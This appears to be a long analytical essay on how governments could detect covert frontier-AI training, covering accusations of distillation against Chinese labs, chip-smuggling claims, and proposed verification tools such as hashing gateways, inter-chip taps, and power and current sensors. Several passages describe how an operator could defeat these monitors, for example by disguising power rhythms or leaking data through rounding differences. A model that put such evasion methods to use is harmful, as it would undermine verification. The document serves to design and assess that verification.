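In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found that articles on fission had disappeared from the American journals, and that leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working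 on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. American physicists had begun to withhold papers in 1940, at first voluntarily.

The letter's effect is less certain. Soviet agents had already reported on British bomb research in 1941, so Moscow had other reasons to restart its own work later in 1942. But Flyorov had reached the right conclusion by reading in a library, without intercepting anything.

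His inference worked because fission was a crowded new field in which physicists normally rushed to publish and had no obvious commercial reason to stop. AI companies have many commercial reasons not to publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition as well as safety. An AI researcher who stops publishing has usually joined a company like OpenAI, not a covert project.

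Suppose 10,000 researchers publish regularly. In one year, 50 of them stop because they join a secret project, and 5% of the others stop because a company hires them. An analyst looking for researchers who stopped publishing would find about 550, of whom only one in eleven worked on the project.

A closer equivalent to Flyorov's missing articles would be a group of researchers who disappeared from professional life altogether. People who join a company usually still have a public job title, go to conferences and call their old colleagues. If several specialists in large-scale training gave up all three within a few months, and no known employer had hired them, an agency would have reason to investigate. Metadata could add to the suspicion, for instance if their phones all disconnected from the network near the same gate every morning.

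To notice such a change, an agency needs a record of what was normal beforehand. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses public sources to identify who in China is working towards general AI, and proposes a "watchboard" to monitor them with lists of indicators and keywords. Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections, systematically reviews scientific literature, and thinks the practice would transfer easily to public AI research. A careful state could defeat a simple version of this monitoring by having its secret staff publish a minor paper now and then.

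### A state that isolates its staff and buys at home

A determined state could house its engineers on a closed site, take away their phones and buy everything from domestic companies. The Soviet Union put many of its nuclear weapons scientists in closed cities that it left off public maps. Suppliers would still exchange emails and payments, but mostly inside the country, where foreign interceptors have the least access. Harack and colleagues add that intelligence on AI programmes cannot be relied on, because security practices change. An interception method may stop working once the target hears about it.

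One reply is that few states could build everything themselves. A state without ASML's chip-printing machines would probably have to use less efficient chips, and so would need more chips, electricity and people to achieve the same result. C4ADS found documents from 2024 and 2025 that still referred to foreign technology for projects in Xinjiang, although American export controls on advanced chips were already in force. Harack and colleagues also point out that money and skilled people are limited, so the more a country puts into its known chip production, the less it has left for a secret production line.

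Before engineers are isolated at a closed site, they have ordinary phones and colleagues, and somebody has to approach them about the job. Anyone who turns the job down still knows it exists. An agency that has stored enough metadata can search back from a suspicious site or person to see who was in touch before the phones fell out of use.

These replies are weakest against a state that uses engineers and chips it already has. Engineers at an existing military laboratory may have been isolated for years, so nobody would notice a change in their behaviour. The state also wouldn't have to buy chips if it had set some aside before anyone began to count them. Even this project would need repairs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B, most of them due to hardware faults. Unless the state had also stockpiled spare parts, it would eventually have to order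 them.

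## What governments have said they know about foreign training

Intelligence agencies rarely publish what they learn about a rival's AI projects, so outsiders cannot tell how often any of these methods succeeds. The public record consists mainly of American officials' accusations against Chinese companies and China's replies. None of these accusations revealed an unknown project. The companies had released their models or were about to, and the officials claimed to know undisclosed details, such as where some of the training data came from and which chips the companies used for training.

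### The advisory of September 2026

The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, evading regional restrictions and breaking the American companies' terms of use. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and the agencies accept that the technique is legitimate.

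The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The table gives examples from the agencies' lists.

| Company | When | American models it used | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Legal work, writing and question answering, for R1 and V3 |
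| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Mathematics and software engineering |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and multi-step tasks, for Step 4 |
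| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies say the companies often used "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access to American models and hide where requests come from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

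Some entries are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek did release updated versions of V3 later that year, so the agencies may have been careless about dates rather than wrong about the copying. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot could have used it without deception.

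The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, but the volume they state doesn't establish that. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1% of that. A small amount of data can matter a lot in the later stages of training, when developers use relatively few worked examples to teach a model to reason. But a token count alone can't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

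If the agencies are right, distillation also makes it harder to estimate the size of a run. A model can perform well after a fairly small run because its FLOP total excludes the computation used to train its teacher model. An analyst who estimated a rival's computing power from the quality of its models would then guess too high. The agencies similarly call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data, although SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offer no independent accounting.

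### What a provider can see in its own records

The agencies recommend that American companies watch for several signs of distillation. The first column below lists these signs, following Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An API (second row) is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
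|---|---|---|
| Constant use, day and night, with no idle periods | People sleep and programs do not | A business runs automated jobs overnight |
| An odd ratio of subscription use to API use | Subscriptions have a fixed price and are meant for people, so running a program through them can be cheaper than paying for each token | A programmer uses a coding assistant all day |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum | Most customers take time to find uses for a model | A customer has moved from another provider |
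| Many accounts that behave alike | One operator may be spreading its requests to stay under each account's limit | The accounts belong to colleagues doing similar work |
| Sudden changes in identifying data | The operator may have started to disguise where requests come from | The customer has changed its network |

Since each sign has innocent explanations, a provider would want to see several together. SecureWorld lists other signs from the advisory, including accounts with similar registration and payment details and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies also say MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. They take this as evidence that MiniMax was watching for releases and had its systems ready.

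In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security reports. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach within weeks, so a provider has to look at the accounts together to see cause for alarm.

Someone watching a cable would find these exchanges much harder to detect. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 128 GB at four bytes per token. Spread over a year, this is about 0.03 Mb/s, less than a hundredth of one high-definition video stream. The data that software adds to each piece of text could multiply this rate many times without making the traffic conspicuous. The requests would also be encrypted, and those from a transfer station would be mixed with other customers'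 requests.

The provider doesn't have this problem, because it is at one end of the connection. It can see the account, payment details and full text, so nobody needs to intercept a cable to find any of the signs in the table. But it may not be able to see who is behind a transfer station.

### How much the agencies found out for themselves

American companies made these accusations before their government did. In early 2025 OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies under investigation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

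Anthropic disclosed in outline how it connected the accounts to the three Chinese companies. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, Anthropic used IP addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It had no evidence that the Chinese government was directly coordinating the campaigns. Anthropic shared its findings with US authorities.

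The White House made its own accusation on 23 April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. As the basis for the accusation, he wrote only that the government "has information indicating" such campaigns, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

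Those are the three companies Anthropic named in February, and "tens of thousands" of accounts would fit its figure of 24,000. Officials may have had other information, but they could also have been repeating what companies told them. If they were repeating the companies, the memo and the cable add the government's endorsement but no independent evidence.

The September advisory also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and it contains details that would be hard to get from a provider's logs. For example, the agencies describe central systems in China that strip identifying data from requests and choose the cheapest route. They also state which Chinese models were trained on which American models' answers. Anthropic might notice someone collecting answers from Claude Fable 5, but it could not tell from its logs that Moonshot used them to train Kimi K3.

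The part of the advisory that attributes the campaigns to each company gives no source for these details. The agencies could have learned them from intercepted messages, a former employee, a company that runs a transfer station, or software that a Chinese company had published. The link to a particular model might even be a guess based on timing. The NSA's involvement doesn't show that the information came from intercepted messages, because the agency also works on cybersecurity and often signs advisories that draw on companies' data.

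SecureWorld notes that the agencies only infer that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns, and present no direct evidence that it directed or coordinated them.

### China's reply

On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation "baseless and without legal basis", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies from competition. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

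China's Foreign Ministry also rejected the claims and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP's questions. The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had "provided no evidence".

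The Commerce Ministry's denial was general. Its spokesperson defended distillation at length but did not respond to the American list item by item or say whether any of the six companies had used the models listed. The American accusation was detailed, but little evidence for it has been published.

The spokesperson also said that US companies' own reports show that they "extensively distill Chinese models". This claim rests on published documents, so it would be easier to check than the American claims if the spokesperson had named the reports. The charge of double standards has some support. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted during cross-examination that his American company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. But xAI's conduct doesn't show whether the six Chinese companies did what the agencies say.

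### DeepSeek's chips

Officials have also made claims about hardware, with even less explanation. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model, DeepSeek-V4, on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The training could have violated US export controls. The official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them.

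Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Arab News' version of the report. Particle.news' *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips* called the claim unconfirmed, and apparently nobody had publicly confirmed or disproved it by December.

The official added that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces that might show it had used American chips. That makes the claim very difficult to test, because a model without such traces would fit the official's prediction. If the government knew of a plan to remove them, it had probably heard from someone at DeepSeek or read their messages. But the official may have been guessing what a company in that position would do.

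An earlier report, published in December 2025 by the technology news site The Information, cited unnamed sources who said that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), buyers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited until server companies had inspected the sites, then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. The Decoder reports that Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centres but would follow up on tips.

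The smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips because they were easier to transport. At that size, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 1,250 servers, and people would have to take each one apart, pack it and get it through customs. That would involve many people whom an agency could recruit or intercept, or a journalist could call. The official's account fits The Information's, but the two may share a source, or the official may have read the article.

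A senior State Department official, also unnamed, had made a similar claim in June 2025. The official said in an interview that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Neither side published enough evidence for others to judge which account was right.

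The official who spoke in February 2026 may also have had a political motive. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, and opponents of that decision would have welcomed a report that DeepSeek was already breaking the rules. According to Deccan Herald, the official would not comment on how the news might affect DeepSeek's chances of buying H200s. The claim may still be true, but the possible motive is a reason to want better evidence than an unnamed official's word.

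### Which claims came from signals

None of the officials publicly identified interception as the basis for these claims. The distillation claims probably rest largely on providers' records, because the providers were the first to make those claims and could see most of the signs themselves. The Information's account of the smuggling relied on human sources. The claim about Inner Mongolia could have come from satellites, suppliers, informants, intercepted messages or some combination of them. We can infer little from the official's refusal to explain, since an official would protect a valuable source and might also avoid admitting to a weak one.

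The public cases are also a poor sample of what agencies know. An agency can publish a finding based on a company's logs without losing access to anything, but if it publishes one based on an intercepted phone, it may lose access to that phone. Published claims therefore probably rely on company records more often than secret ones do, so the lack of a public success for interception is only weak evidence that interception fails.

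Outsiders can check little of this. Anyone can question a Chinese model and see whether it calls itself Claude, but the web contains so many of Claude's answers that a developer could have trained on them by accident. An auditor with access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs could test the claims about accounts, though the companies would have to expose customers' conversations and some of their detection methods. A satellite image might confirm that DeepSeek has a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it would not show whether the servers contain Blackwell chips.

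## Network taps and power meters installed by agreement

Neither government has published evidence about DeepSeek's chips that the other would have to accept. Under an agreement, the operator of a data centre could let inspectors install a sensor whose design both sides had already examined. The operator would know where the sensor was and what it measured, so the inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise. But they could put it in places an outside interceptor can hardly reach, such as behind the point where the site decrypts its traffic, or around the power cable of a single chip.

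### A gateway that fingerprints the uplink

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design in April.

The device relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data. Inspectors who hold the hash of a message can't read the message, but if the operator later hands over a message, they can tell whether it is the original.

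The scheme works as follows:

1. Encrypted traffic arrives at the site, which decrypts it and passes it to the device. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
2. The device removes places where the operator could hide a message outside the content. It overwrites technical fields that a sender can normally choose and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, it combines one from each side, so neither side controls the result.
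3. It computes a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the inspectors, over a separate fibre. Both sides record the time.
4. The operator stores the content.
5. Later, the inspectors pick any hash they like. The operator sends the matching content, such as a user's question and the model's answer, to a separate facility.
6. The facility reruns the work and computes the hash again, without showing the inspectors the content. If the two hashes match, the inspectors accept that the site did the work it declared.

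Passive splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

Hashes protect the content only if the inspectors can't guess it. If each hash covered a single token, the inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

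The device is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving the site unnoticed, but it does not prevent the training itself. If the operator sent out the 810 GB of weights from a secret run, the hashed traffic would include the file, and the operator would have to explain it. If the operator kept the secret model on site and let customers use it, a rerun with the declared model would give different answers from the ones customers received.

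In principle, enough successful checks would show that the declared work left no time or chips for a large hidden job, but only if that work kept the site busy. If it filled only half of the chips' time, the hashes wouldn't account for the other half, and inspectors would need other sensors to find out what the chips were doing then.

### What the gateway would cost and what could defeat it

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the team's time. Storage would cost more. They assume a site with 100,000 chips that sends its users 200 million tokens a second. Chatbot services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so the site would send 320 Gb/s, fifty times as much as the tokens alone. Storing a year of that traffic would take 1,260 PB of hard drives,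 costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the operator could compress the data or leave out the formatting.

The design's biggest assumption is that data can leave the building only through the device. Inspectors would have to guard against hidden cables and transmitters, including signals sent over the power lines, and the design does not cover how to do this. It also assumes that the site mainly serves customers. At a site with permission to train, inspectors would have to rerun parts of long training jobs, which is a different and probably harder task.

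Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gb/s. But hardware for similar jobs already runs at that speed, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable taps to timestamp trades.

A harder problem is that a model's answers are not perfectly repeatable. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so an honest rerun may not match exactly. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At a fully used site with 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days.

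The remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable. DeepSeek has published software that reportedly does this for a large commercial model with little loss of speed. If other developers adopted such software and logged exactly how they ran each job, inspectors could rerun a job and require the answers to match exactly. The design would still not limit secret messages sent into the site.

### Taps and speed limits between chips

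Monitoring at the gateway misses the traffic most typical of training, because that traffic never leaves the building. Baker and colleagues' scheme would record it with network taps on the links between chips. For example, inspectors might rerun one step of a training job the operator had declared, using a small cluster that both sides had secured. If the gradients didn't match the ones the taps had recorded, the chips had been doing something other than the declared job.

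A hidden run would have to exchange gradients even if its results never left the site, so these taps could catch training that monitoring at the gateway would miss. But an operator could not store all the traffic. The internal network that trained Llama 3.1-405B had a capacity of about 6.4 Pb/s, or 69 million TB a day. The operator would probably keep hashes of the traffic and recreate the traffic itself from saved copies of the model when inspectors asked for it.

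Hashing at these speeds looks feasible. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash a 400 Gb/s link with 13% of its circuits. Analysing the data is harder. Baker and colleagues say it is an open research problem to prove, from the data exchanged between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared work. They also say that someone still has to design suitable taps or find existing ones.

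Inspectors could instead limit the bandwidth of each group of 128 chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, which wouldn't require them to read or store anything. A limit of 1 Gb/s per group wouldn't slow down a group serving a model, which would send about 410 Mb/s, including the formatting, at 2,000 tokens a second per chip. But if the group tried to join a training run like Llama 3.1-405B's by the conventional method, it would take 1.8 hours to send one set of gradients, compared with the ten seconds assumed earlier for a whole training step.

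The group could still train a model by itself, but only a fairly small one. If its chips were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, it would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's prohibition begins.

Training methods that exchange updates less often weaken this protection. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded only about 12.5 Mb/s on average, far below the limit in this example. A limit strict enough to stop such training would also stop the group from serving customers at full speed, so inspectors would have to combine the limit with some check on content, such as the gateway's hashes.

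### The rhythm of training in the power supply

A power meter doesn't copy data, so it can't leak a model or a customer's messages, but it can still give evidence of training. In a large synchronised run, the chips draw less power while they exchange gradients than while they compute. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, simulates runs in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by around 30% during each exchange.

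The rhythm isn't steady. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of the simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a frequency as it moves:

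1. Cut five minutes of power readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how far every frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the typical level.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping around too much.
4. Report training if the path's score is above a threshold.

With N frames, the score is

V = (1/N) × (ΣL − ΣJ).

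L is the logarithm of the power at the path's frequency in a frame, relative to the typical level. J is how far the path's frequency moves from one frame to the next, in steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second. A training run scores well because its frequency stands out in almost every frame and moves slowly. Serving a model produces random peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses points.

The tracker found at least 96% of the simulated runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A fairly simple meter can do this, but a billing meter that records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes is too slow. The meter must also be between the chips and any equipment that smooths the site's power demand, which an operator may install to protect the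 grid.

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would give an innocent site about three alarms a day. To avoid this, the researchers combined the windows into one test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. They then tried eight ways of concealing the training. The most effective one hid the training in up to 73% of windows, but the combined test flagged 44% of those runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and at least 87% within a day. This test would have missed nearly all the rest however long the meter ran.

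With the most effective concealment, a small test model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to learn as much, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings in the evader's favour. If large models needed the same proportion of extra computation, a one-month run on 10,000 H100s would take nearly two months, which would nearly double the time available to detect it with the meter.

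The tracker detects a regular schedule, not training itself. A faulty power controller or regular batches of customer requests could also trigger it. An alarm would therefore give inspectors a reason to look further but would not prove a violation.

The data are also synthetic, because the researchers had no measurements from a real site with many chips. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they had to design the simulated serving themselves and have not checked it against real power readings. The speed of the rhythm is also uncertain for the largest models. The ten-second step assumed earlier for Llama 3.1-405B corresponds to 0.1 cycles per second, well below the range the tracker searches. Inspectors could extend the range downwards, but they would need longer frames.

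### Estimating the amount of computation from energy

The rhythm doesn't show how large a run is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* whether the total energy would. Every operation uses some energy, so a meter reading limits how many operations could have run. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and a meter outside the chip shows none of these.

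Suppose that the declared work consists of D operations, each of which could have used between r₁ and r₂ joules, and that a hidden operation uses at least r₃. The largest hidden computation that the energy reading can't rule out is then

H = (D × (r₂ − r₁) + E) ÷ r₃,

where E is the uncertainty about the energy used for other purposes, such as cooling. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which sets a second ceiling.

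On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case amount of hidden computation was 1.16 times what the machine could have computed at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because chips run some formats faster than others. A real operator might not be able to reach this theoretical maximum, but a schedule designed to keep the energy looking normal hid at least 0.41 on the same measure. The maximum fell to 0.059 when the researchers gave the inspectors the most favourable conditions, including the ability to rerun the declared work at the same chip settings.

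At full speed, 10,000 H100s could do 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the A100 figures applied to them, the 0.41 schedule could hide about 10²⁵ operations, roughly the European threshold. Even under the conditions most favourable to detection, 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations could be hidden, which is above the draft treaty's proposed prohibition threshold. A power meter alone is therefore much better for flagging possible training than for enforcing a FLOP limit.

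### Measurements at each chip

Sensors closer to the chips pick up details that a site's main meter averages away. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second.

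| Study | Hardware tested | Accuracy at identifying training | Detection of the hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine models of chip | 98.2% | 43–87% |

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their detector on models that were new to it. They found that training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in current when the chip updates the model's parameters. They also tried four ways of disguising training. For three of them, the detector still caught the training at least 99% of the time once it had been given examples of the other disguises. All four slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

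The probe belongs to the inspectors, so the operator's software can't falsify what it measures. But somebody has to fit a probe to every chip the inspectors want to watch, and probably guard it. The study covers only a single chip, and nobody yet knows how well the detector would work on other hardware.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses built-in readings, which need no new sensors, and it worked almost perfectly on types of chip that were not in its training data. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training jobs that ran on several chips at once, which resemble a large run more than single-chip jobs do. However, the operator's software reports the readings and could send false ones. The classifier's accuracy therefore depends on tamper-resistant hardware that, according to Kimpson and colleagues, does not exist yet.

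A detector can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this in November with a probe on one H200 and a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

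That false-alarm figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. It served a model for less than half an hour, with no false alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. If the inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the detector raises an alarm almost whenever the chip does it, so they soon notice the mistake. A recording that the operator has corrupted is more dangerous, because the detector can then miss hidden training and raise no alarms at all. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, test the detector regularly with known training, and spread the recordings over several sessions. With recordings from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

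An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. In the same experiment, the alarm sounded almost constantly during ordinary computing unrelated to AI. An agreement would therefore have to require operators to declare everything their chips do, which would be a lot for a company that serves many models to changing numbers of customers.

### Sites that have no sensor

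These sensors are best suited to case (b), forbidden training inside a known data centre. They could also help with case (c), where the developer spreads a run over many small sites, but only if those sites have accepted sensors. Gateways could then show that several sites were regularly exchanging files, and the operators would have to explain the exchanges. Sites too small to fall under the agreement would have no gateways.

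The sensors don't help in case (a), a hidden data centre, because inspectors can't install them in a building they don't know about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computing from their design. Good sensors at known sites might even encourage a determined violator to build a hidden site.

Network taps and power meters at known sites would make it harder to supply a covert site with chips from them. If an operator secretly moved 10,000 H100s out of a monitored data centre, the site's power draw could fall by about 13 MW, and the operator would have to explain the drop or find another use for the power. Chips that had never been in a monitored site would cause no such drop.

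## False alarms, corroboration and the smallest site that can be found

An agency looking for a site that has no sensor has to rely on clues from outside, such as odd traffic, an order for chillers, a satellite image, or a group of engineers who have dropped out of sight. Each clue has innocent explanations, and innocent sites vastly outnumber hidden ones. An agency that acted on single clues would therefore be wrong nearly every time.

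### Why one alarm cannot accuse anyone

Suppose an agency checks 20,000 sites, of which 5 are secretly training models. Its detector catches 90% of the training sites and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and the detector is probably far better than any that works on uplink traffic. The number of sites is more realistic. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. That is enough power for about 100 H100s.

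The detector flags 4 or 5 of the hidden sites. It also flags 1% of the 19,995 innocent ones, which is about 200, so only 2% of its alarms are correct. If the agency then checks the flagged sites with an equally accurate independent source, about 2 of the 200 innocent sites remain flagged, along with about 4 of the hidden ones.

| Independent sources that all flag the site | Hidden sites flagged, out of 5 | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
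|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| Two | 4.1 | 2 | 67% |
| Three | 3.6 | 0.02 | Over 99% |

Accuracy improves this fast because an alarm from each source multiplies the odds that a site is hidden by 90, since a hidden site is 90 times as likely as an innocent one to set off the detector (90% against 1%). Those odds are about 1 to 4,000 before any alarm, 1 to 44 after one, about 2 to 1 after two, and about 180 to 1 after three.

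This accuracy means the agency misses more hidden sites, because only 73% of them are flagged by all three sources. If the agency instead investigates any site flagged by at least two sources, it catches 97% of the hidden sites but also flags about six innocent ones, so only 45% of its alarms are right. That may be accurate enough to justify requesting an inspection, but not imposing sanctions or bombing a building.

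The result also depends on how many sites the agency has to consider. Pilz and Heim put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325. If the agency could restrict its search to 1,000 such sites and 5 were hidden, 31% of the alarms from one detector would be right. But these counts cover only buildings labelled as data centres. If a developer might have disguised a site as a warehouse or a factory, the agency could have to consider two million buildings, and even when three sources agreed, they would be right only 65% of the time.

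### When two sources are really one

An innocent site flagged by one source is often more likely than other innocent sites to be flagged by the next, and the table does not allow for this. A bitcoin mine draws steady power, gives off a lot of heat and has large cooling equipment, so a site that sets off a power meter may well set off a thermal camera too. If half of the innocent sites flagged by one source are also flagged by the other, 100 false alarms remain instead of 2, and the share of alarms that are right rises only from 2% to 4%. If one in ten is flagged by both, the share is 17%, still far below the 67% in the table.

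Sources can also share an origin. Two agencies might each report that a company is buying smuggled chips without realising they heard it from the same broker. Counting the reports separately would multiply the odds twice for one piece of evidence.

Misses can also be correlated. If three sources each miss 10% of hidden sites independently, all three will miss only one site in a thousand. But a state that builds underground to avoid satellites will probably also generate its own power and take away its engineers' phones, so a site that escapes one source is likely to escape the others. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues has the same problem, because its six layers are much weaker in combination if one well-planned effort at secrecy can defeat several.

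An agency learns more from sources that have little in common. A chiller company's invoice and the movements of an engineer's phone could both mislead an analyst about the same building, but probably for different reasons.

### How one source directs another

Baker points out that some methods are cheap to use widely but raise many false alarms, while others are reliable but expensive, so it can be efficient to screen with the cheap methods and use the expensive ones only at the sites they flag. He compares this to pooled testing for a disease, in which a laboratory tests many people's samples together, then individually tests only the people in positive pools.

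Nuclear inspections work roughly this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no comprehensive process of its own for finding secret facilities, so it relies on the intelligence tips for screening. In states that have accepted an agreement called an Additional Protocol, the agency's inspectors can then ask to visit a suspect place and take environmental samples. Governments created these protocols after Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons at secret sites in the early 1990s.

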